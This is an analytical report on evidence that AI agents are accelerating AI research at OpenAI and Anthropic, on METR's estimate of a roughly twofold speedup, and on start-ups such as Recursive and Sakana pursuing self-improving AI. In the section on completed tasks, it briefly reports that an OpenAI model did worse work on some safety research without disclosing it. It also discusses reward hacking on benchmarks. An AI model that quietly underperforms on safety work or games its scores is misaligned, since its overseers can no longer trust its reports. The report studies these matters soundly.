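The evidence on how much faster a lab improves its models when its own researchers have AI agents comes from inside the companies, mostly OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of it is much stronger than the rest. Benchmarks don't measure this speedup, because they test what an agent can do alone on a task that someone else has prepared.

The available measures track different steps in a rough chain. A lab spends money on agents, which work for some number of hours and write code. The code runs experiments, some of the work succeeds, and eventually the lab has a better model. The early steps are easy to count, but a large rise in one may produce only a small rise in the next. The last step is the one that matters, and many things besides AI affect it.

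### Money and working hours

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and OpenAI said the heaviest 10% of its users were using more than $7,000 a day. In November, OpenAI reported that the median had reached $2,400 a day.

These figures show that researchers find agents worth using when the company pays for them, but they don't measure what the company gets in return. Usage is also very uneven. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people seemed comfortable running many agents at once, while most used them more hesitantly.

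Working time is slightly more informative. As of mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one that humans worked. Until June, the agents' total had been below the human total.

But an hour of agent time does not equal an hour of a person's time. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend all night on a dead end. Four agents working for an hour on the same bug count as four hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

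### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of work.

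Even a real speed-up in coding has a limited effect on research as a whole. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time on a project, and AI makes it ten times faster while everything else stays the same. The project then takes

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

of its original time, so it goes 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times faster. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Coding now makes up only about 6% of the project, so making it twice as fast again would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.61. OpenAI makes the same point about its own data, that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. Anthropic expects code review to become one of these bottlenecks if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

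A lab that did the same kind of projects 1.56 times faster would produce 1.56 times as much code. Anthropic produces eight times as much, so its projects must have changed. The code may be wordier, or people may be writing code that is barely useful. They may also be doing research differently, for instance by trying ten versions of an idea when they once would have thought hard about which one to try.

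Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies if the last explanation is largely right. He used a standard economic formula in which code can partly replace other research work:

*U* = *M*^β

Here *M* is the factor by which code output increased, β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, and *U* is the factor by which a researcher's total output increased. If β is one half, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. If β is 40%, the share used above, *U* is about 2.3.

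Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor or a good replacement. If it is a poor replacement, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code implies that coding has become about 23 times faster per hour, which frees a great deal of time for other work. If it is a good replacement, researchers will spend most of their time on coding, and a coding speed-up of about five times is enough to explain the increase.

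The estimated gain depends heavily on how much a line of code is worth. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same work, a figure near the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4 times. A version of Kwa's model that also allows for AI helping less with important code then gives an output gain of only 1.84 to 2.08 times. His central guess is about 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

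A lab whose researchers get 2.8 times as much done will still not progress 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rough estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research and development is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, the eightfold rise in code speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Any discount for wordy or unimportant code would lower that figure.

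### Experiments and completed tasks

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, which would have led researchers to run more experiments even without Codex.

The share of tasks that agents complete is a more direct measure of useful research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents are given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finish 46% of them. OpenAI's figure for March was 23%. The rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

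How much time this saves depends on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, briefing and checking take 15 minutes, and the person does the whole task after a failure. At a success rate of 46%, the average time is

0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours

This makes the person about 1.6 times faster. The same calculation gives a speedup of 3.4 times for monitoring training runs, but only 1.2 times for serving code. If briefing and checking take an hour, handing over serving code takes an average of 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 hours, longer than the three hours the person would need alone. A failure that slips through the check could waste even more time.

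Success rates are also hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rate can stay flat as agents improve if researchers give them harder tasks, or rise without any improvement if they are given more routine monitoring. OpenAI's September analysis sorted tasks by estimated length to reduce this problem. It used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed much of the open-ended work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reported in November that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this, so task difficulty is not the only reason success rates differ.

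Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because another copy of Claude judged the sessions and people could help along the way provided they didn't have to correct anything.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, where outside tests had found agents weakest. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Given only the work up to that point, various models suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later, won 64%. Anthropic chose moments at which people had made mistakes, so the test does not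 show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful, although a Claude judge may prefer the way newer Claude models reason.

Google's best-known comparable results are savings on particular jobs, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. These savings are more concrete than a count of agent hours, but they are weak evidence of the pace of Google's research as a whole.

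### What researchers believe

Labs can also ask their staff to estimate the speed-up. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, in informal polls on the company's chat system, staff put the speed-up from its best internal model at about 12 times on average.

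People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2025) let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. The programmers believed AI was making them faster, but the tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer. Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to be careful with polls about AI speedups.

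Gains in speed can overstate gains in value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median person reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but might not have built it at all otherwise. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and framing of the report's staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

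### How METR estimated that progress had doubled

The strongest evidence so far concerns the models themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

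Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. It can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, including old models that fail the newest benchmarks and new ones that get nearly everything right on the oldest. OpenAI tracks its own version, and its November report lists the index, along with code and experiments, as an output of research.

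METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, and its main estimate is that the rate increased 1.9-fold. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Together, these figures imply an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The analysis included models that Anthropic had never released, dated from when most employees could use them. Those dates reflect the pace of research better than release dates, which also depend on business and safety decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

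| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

The confidence interval is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

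That assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. Nobody can directly measure whether going from 60% to 80% is a larger step on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Recent models will seem to have advanced faster if the index spaces hard tasks further apart, but much of the acceleration disappears if the spacing is closer. Most of the alternatives that METR tried fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone aren't enough to choose between 1.1 and 2.9.

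The estimate is lower when it includes all developers' models, which is another reason for caution. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### A faster trend or a single jump?

An index can also rise quickly for a year without any lasting change in the pace of research. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds a one-time 7 points, that year's gain is 22 points, almost 1.5 times the usual rate. The next year's gain will be back to 15.

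dprkay thinks something like this explains part of METR's result. Mythos is a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus family, and its first member scored well above the old trend. A jump at that point followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches the data quite well. On this view Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate suggests. METR's own reply to the idea of a jump alone is that newer unreleased models have kept up the faster trend. That is fairly persuasive against a jump with no acceleration afterwards, and much less so against dprkay's combination of the two.

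METR also accepts that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. The best models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind AECI, which makes differences among them harder to measure.

A single good idea can also speed up progress without any help from AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. People developed that method. The first such models appeared in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't by itself explain a change in late 2025.

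### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had sped up their research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Both could be right about their own part of the company. The extra experiments, though, are ones that researchers had previously judged not worth a day or two of work.

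Taken at face value, 80% of a doubling means that AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times faster. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the pace would have been 1.2. The 1.7 figure is close to the 1.77 that Kwa derived from lines of code in July, although he looked at an earlier period and relied on rough assumptions.

Most of the speedup still comes from AI helping people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

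Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Compute did not speed up, so for overall progress to double, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast.
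2. Better methods require experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has not sped up either, the gain in labour must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. The easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. Keeping up the pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people would provide without AI.

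Greenblatt's formula gives a much lower answer, because a doubling requires only about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)). The formula applies to research and development as a whole and omits Cotra's first and third steps. The gap between 3.5 and 10 comes entirely from assumptions that nobody outside the labs can currently check.

Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement adds little support. One can also reverse her argument. If AI had made researchers only 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa guessed for the spring, her second step would give an improvement in methods of about 1.6 times (√2.5), and overall progress would speed up by less than that. Either the gains grew quickly between spring and October, or one of the models is wrong, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

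### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key measurements from intermediate stages of the work, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where the removals affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

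Anthropic said that the information could help other developers speed up. That is believable, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help any competitor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

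There are some reasons to worry about that judgement. METR depends on companies for access, and it says that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It relied on the company's scores for the unreleased models and did not test them itself.

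Anthropic may also have had mixed feelings about the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be moving fast. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so METR's expectations do not seem to have biased it toward this result.

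The public evidence supports some acceleration but is too weak to establish a doubling. The case for a roughly twofold speedup, and especially for AI as its main cause, rests on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, and notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Agents also did best on such tasks in outside tests, so the acceleration may be smaller in open-ended work.

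### Anthropic's own threshold

The precise number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning sign. As Cotra describes the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's speedup of its research was well short of a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective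 investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

METR's doubling doesn't quite settle this, because METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. If progress during one stretch of that period was 20% faster than the average, a pace of 2 falls to about 1.7 when measured against that stretch. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to show than the share of the speedup due to AI, which METR estimated. A company measuring its own progress can defend a claim to be above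 or below the threshold, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

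## Which organisations are pursuing AI-designed AI, and what have they shown?

OpenAI and Anthropic automate research because it helps them build models to sell. Several newer and much smaller organisations have made automated AI research, or AI-designed hardware, their main purpose. They have no large research staff whose speed anyone could measure, so the evidence about them is mostly benchmark results and released software.

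Two of these companies have almost the same name. Recursive Superintelligence, which usually calls itself Recursive, is trying to automate the work of AI researchers. Ricursive Intelligence, spelled with an "i", uses AI to design computer chips.

| Organisation | Started | Resources | Goal | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 2015, 2021, 2010 | Thousands of staff each and very large computing budgets | Better models, increasingly through automated research | In-house research agents, AlphaEvolve |
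| Recursive Superintelligence | About January 2026 | $650 million raised, fewer than 30 staff in May 2026, $410 million cloud agreement | Automate AI research, then other sciences | Three benchmark results in June 2026, the Flint model in October |
| Sakana AI's RSI Lab | 2026, inside a company that began in 2023 | A national-scale computing budget, modest by US and Chinese standards | Self-improvement that needs little compute | The AI Scientist, ShinkaEvolve, a share in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
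| Ricursive Intelligence | 2025 | $335 million raised by early 2026 | AI that designs the chips AI runs on | The founders' work on AlphaChip, which predates the company |

Mirendil and Inherent Labs are two more start-ups with an aim like Recursive's. Weco AI, which built AIDE², belongs in the same group.

The leading labs can immediately apply a discovery to models and machines they already run. At OpenAI, GPT-5.5 developed a way of dividing work among processors that made text generation more than 20% faster, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). The labs also publish some of their research in a form others can check. For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues released the code for Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors.

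### Recursive's money and its thesis

Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs Recursive with seven co-founders, most of them from large AI companies. The company announced itself on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that the company had not yet published any concrete technical results. The investors were paying for the founders and the idea, though Nvidia and AMD also had a commercial reason, since a company that runs experiments around the clock needs a lot of chips.

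According to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, Recursive first aims to build a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI before moving on to other sciences. In its announcement, the company said the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation".

Unlike autoresearch's greedy search, an open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of solution, and sometimes new problems, and saves promising ones that are not currently the best. The usual comparison is with biological evolution. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew, and selecting only for flight would have eliminated them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives this idea some support, because it did better when it kept its weaker agents in the archive. GV says four Recursive employees worked on that paper with Jeff Clune,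 one of Recursive's founders.

Deciding what to save is difficult because a search with no fixed score can keep producing novelty without producing anything useful, as Lenat's AM did when it defined numbers that are both odd and even. Recursive deals with this by keeping people in charge of the goals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, quotes Socher as saying that the company defines both the rewards and the environments in which its AI improves. This is sensible, but it means people still have to choose the problems, which was the hardest part of research for agents in outside tests.

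### The June 2026 results

Recursive published its first technical results on 11 June. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and checks each apparent gain for luck and reward hacking. The company tested it on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
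| NanoChat: bits per byte after five minutes of training | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
| NanoGPT speedrun: seconds to reach a set loss | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% less time |
| SOL-ExecBench: average score on 235 GPU programs | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap |

Recursive chose all three partly because they have a clear score and fairly little noise. They are good tests of a search system, but they provide little evidence about open-endedness because each has a fixed goal that somebody else had already set.

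The NanoChat task is the one Karpathy built for autoresearch. Bits per byte can be read as a measure of compression. A model that scores 0.9372 could in principle compress 1,000 bytes of text (8,000 bits) into about 937 bits, and Recursive's model would need about 911. At this stage, even a small saving takes a lot of training. Recursive's recipe reached the score of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best recipe, cutting training time by a bit less than a quarter.

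That previous best came from autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same task. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the project's best entry and averaged its score over ten random seeds. The averaging makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gain, but Recursive itself decided which parts of its rival's code counted as hacks. In a second experiment, the system started from a plain, untuned model that scored 1.059 and lowered the score to 0.9344, which also beat the project's result.

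It is less clear that the ideas were new. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said the system had found "truly interesting novel ideas" and gave hashed bigram and trigram tables as an example. A bigram table stores a learned set of numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so the model's other layers don't have to work out common pairs. Hashing fits the enormous number of possible pairs into a table of limited size. But *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists "Bigram Hash Embedding" as the step that cut the speedrun record from 104.9 seconds to 99.3, well before the record reached the 79.7 seconds that Recursive set out to beat. The trigrams and the way the system mixed the tables into the model may still have been original. Recursive accepts that the language models behind its system may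 have learned many public techniques, including the speedrun community's.

### A record that did not last

Recursive's 2.2-second improvement to the speedrun is a respectable gain in a contest where a typical record since early 2025 has cut the time by about 1%. Amazon (2026) described it as beating "a two-year human leaderboard record", which is misleading because two years was the age of the contest, not the record, and Socher said in his talk that the earlier contestants had often worked with AI.

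Comparisons this close also require identical conditions. When the organisers re-timed an earlier record under new rules, its time rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, a bigger change than Recursive's gain.

Other contestants soon went much faster. Herman Brunborg's list has no entry at 77.5 seconds; it goes from 79.2 to 76.26 and then, in steps, to 67.56. A large set of changes cut the time to 39.9 seconds, and in October Brunborg cut it to 6.7, more than 11 times faster than Recursive's result.

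Brunborg noticed that the CPUs in the contest machine sat mostly idle while its eight GPUs trained the model. He used them to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that appear only a few times in that text, including some from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2.

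This is one striking case, and part of the gain comes from looking text up instead of learning it, so the method may be less useful for training a large model. Still, Brunborg found a resource that the training code hardly used, while most entrants were improving the code itself. Agents rarely took this kind of step in the outside tests.

### Faster GPU programs

The third benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, tests GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication. A score of 1 represents the hardware's estimated performance limit. Recursive's system reduced the average distance from that limit by 18%, from 0.301 to 0.246. This does not mean that a model would train 18% faster, because a real training run uses some kernels constantly and others hardly at all.

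Kernel tasks are prone to reward hacking, as Weco found with its own agents. Socher said that his team had no kernel specialists and worked with Nvidia to rule out hacks. Nvidia is well placed to spot them because it knows its own chips, but it is also an investor in Recursive. The kernel and NanoChat results are six months old, and others may have beaten them since.

Recursive released the code its system produced, so other people can run it and check the scores. But they can't tell from the code how much computing the search used, how many attempts failed or how often a person stepped in. Socher said the NanoChat result took "a little more than a day or two", which would be a very different achievement on eight chips than on a thousand.

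A fair test of Recursive's system would compare it with a much simpler scaffold using the same language model and compute. Earlier work suggests the simpler scaffold would do quite well. A month earlier, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that two standard coding agents, working for two weeks on spare machines, had beaten the human baseline on the contest's optimizer track, needing 2,930 training steps instead of 2,990.

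### Flint

Recursive released its first model, Flint, on 21 October 2026. It is a coding model small enough to run on a laptop, and anyone can download and modify it. In *Introducing Flint*, Recursive says its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop "nearly every part" of what went into the model. The whole project took less than four months, with a few staff working alongside AI agents and no existing model to start from.

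Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) to process each token. The Eureka Machine began with a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It tried other designs and chose one with 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, which it projected would give the best mix of speed and coding ability.

After training, the system looked for ways to store the parameters more compactly. At 16 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes. Constantin (2026) reports Socher's figure of a 71% reduction in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, which would bring that to about 23 gigabytes. The Eureka Machine stored even the output layer at 4 bits, which engineers usually avoid because it can hurt accuracy. It then trained the compressed model to imitate the 16-bit version, and the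 final score was within 0.7 points of the original across Recursive's benchmarks. It also wrote new kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips. Nvidia said this code made Flint 55% faster on one of its machines.

Flint is better evidence than the June results that the Eureka Machine can do useful work, because building a model involves many connected decisions and the product has to work on other people's computers. Recursive says Flint outperforms other mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on coding tasks. But "helped develop" could mean anything from a minor suggestion to a complete design, and nobody built a version of Flint without the Eureka Machine for comparison.

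Flint does not make the process recursive either. It or a successor would have to make the Eureka Machine better at building the next model, which Recursive describes as its goal. The company calls Flint a starting point and says the compact model "may need more guidance" than larger closed ones, so it is not an obvious choice to run a research system. Socher called the improvement of a small outside model in the June experiments an important milestone but "not actual RSI". He reserves that term for an AI that recognises its own shortcomings and updates its entire system, from pre-training to scaffold, in the next version.

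Because Flint was Recursive's first model, the system that produced the June results almost certainly ran on models from other companies. Some of its future progress will therefore come from its suppliers. If the Eureka Machine does better next year, outsiders will need to know which model it used before they credit Recursive.

### What $410 million of computing can buy

In July 2026 Recursive signed a multi-year agreement worth $410 million to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. The sum equals 63% of what it had raised two months earlier.

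If an hour on one AI chip costs $3, the agreement would pay for about 137 million chip-hours. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours for some 10,000 training runs, so Recursive could afford nearly 9,800 searches of that size. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open model in 2024. The whole agreement would cover about four runs like that, with nothing left for experiments.

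A company of Recursive's size can search small models very thoroughly and build something like Flint, but it cannot repeatedly test ideas at the size of a leading model. A lab with much more compute can test an idea on several progressively larger models and find out where it stops working.

The same discovery is also worth more to a larger lab. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If a training run takes 100 million chip-hours, that saves a million, enough for about 70 of Prime Intellect's searches, even though a 1% cut sounds less impressive than anything in Recursive's table. A small company has to sell its discoveries, or turn them into a product, before they can fund more research.

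Size has disadvantages too. A large lab has to serve models and support customers, and its many teams compete for the same chips. The Next Web notes that none of the leading labs has organised its whole business around self-improvement, whereas Recursive can use all of its machines on one problem. This may matter most for ideas that take few resources to test but that a busy lab would not get round to.

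### Can better search make up for scale?

Sakana AI set up its RSI Lab in Tokyo to pursue self-improvement on a "national, rather than hyperscale" computing budget. Japan has plenty of scientific talent but far less compute than the largest American and Chinese companies, and Sakana argues that this limit will force it to find more efficient methods.

Sakana's main evidence is ShinkaEvolve, a program that evolves code much as AlphaEvolve does. It wastes fewer tests by favouring promising programs as parents and filtering out proposals too similar to earlier ones. Sakana says ShinkaEvolve solved hard optimisation problems with only 150 attempts, where AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands. ShinkaEvolve also found a new way to spread work evenly among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. In Sakana's earlier work with Oxford and Cambridge, a language model invented DiscoPOP, a method for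 training other language models on people's preferences.

Another of Sakana's examples is less convincing. Its ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. Sakana says the agent won by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference", but in the same announcement it credits the agent's success partly to "massive inference-time scaling". Both phrases refer to using more computing while the model works. Sakana also lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was a joint project with the University of British Columbia. Some of its authors now work at Recursive, so a forecaster should take care to count it only once across these organisations.

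Efficient search reduces the number of attempts, but the total cost is

number of attempts × cost of each attempt

At $3 per chip-hour, a five-minute autoresearch run costs 25 cents, so 150 attempts cost less than $40. A training run of 31 million chip-hours costs about $93 million, and 150 of those would cost about $14 billion. Even a superb search method therefore has to run most of its experiments on small models, and its value depends on how many of its discoveries still help on large ones. Sakana's argument is strongest for algorithms and kernels, which people can often test cheaply at full scale, and weakest for pre-training.

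Recursive presents open-ended search as its advantage, but it seems to accept that it also needs compute. It committed $410 million to compute, and in December Socher described self-improvement as a spectrum on which "you still need compute, you still need to feed it".

### AI that designs its own chips

Ricursive Intelligence hopes to improve the supply of compute. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google, founded the company in 2025, and investors valued it at $4 billion in early 2026. The founders want to use AI to design better chips, train better AI on those chips, and have that AI design the next generation of chips.

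A better chip speeds up every program that runs on it, including the research system that helped to design it, so the gains can be much broader than those from a better scaffold. But each round of improvement takes much longer. Suppose that a new chip takes 24 months: 15 for design and checking, and nine for manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI cut design and checking to three months, a generation would take 12 months. Even if they were instant, it would still take nine. A mistake can mean manufacturing the chip again, so engineers will want to check an AI's design very carefully.

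The clearest results so far come from companies that already had chips to improve. Google built AlphaEvolve's simplified circuit into one of its own chips. OpenAI has used its models to improve the design of a chip it is developing with Broadcom. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the models had found ways to substantially reduce the area of the chip's circuits. He added that human experts would have found the same improvements, but might have needed another month. OpenAI also advised AMD on the design of its MI450 chips. Large customers often do this, so the advice alone is not evidence that AI designed any part of them.

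## What had the founders achieved before?

Early investors in Recursive and Ricursive had little to judge the companies by except the founders' earlier work. A past result is most informative if others have confirmed it or built on it, the founder contributed a large part of it, and it resembles what the new company wants to do. Few of the founders' best-known results meet all three conditions.

### Recursive's founders

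Richard Socher has run AI research for longer than most of his co-founders, but little of his work concerns automation. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he used neural networks for language when most of the field used other methods. His best-known work from that time is GloVe (2014), which he developed with Jeffrey Pennington and Christopher Manning. It turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Researchers used it widely until models that also use a word's context replaced it. Socher and five colleagues also wrote the paper that introduced ImageNet, the collection of labelled images on which a neural network outperformed other methods in 2012.

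Salesforce bought Richard Socher's start-up MetaMind in 2016 and made him its chief scientist. In 2018, he and three colleagues, including Caiming Xiong, who also co-founded Recursive, trained one model on ten language tasks by phrasing each as a question, such as "What is the summary?" OpenAI's GPT-2 paper cited this project, decaNLP, when it argued that ordinary language can specify which task a model should do.

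The World Economic Forum's official profile of Richard Socher overstates his achievements by crediting him with inventing prompt engineering and the most widely used word and contextual vectors. Google's word2vec came out a year before GloVe, which he co-developed, and was at least as popular. Google's BERT was far more popular than the contextual vectors he worked on at Salesforce. His next company, You.com, began as a consumer search engine and now sells web search to AI developers. His record is good evidence that he can recruit researchers and keep a company going, but much weaker evidence that he can build self-improving AI.

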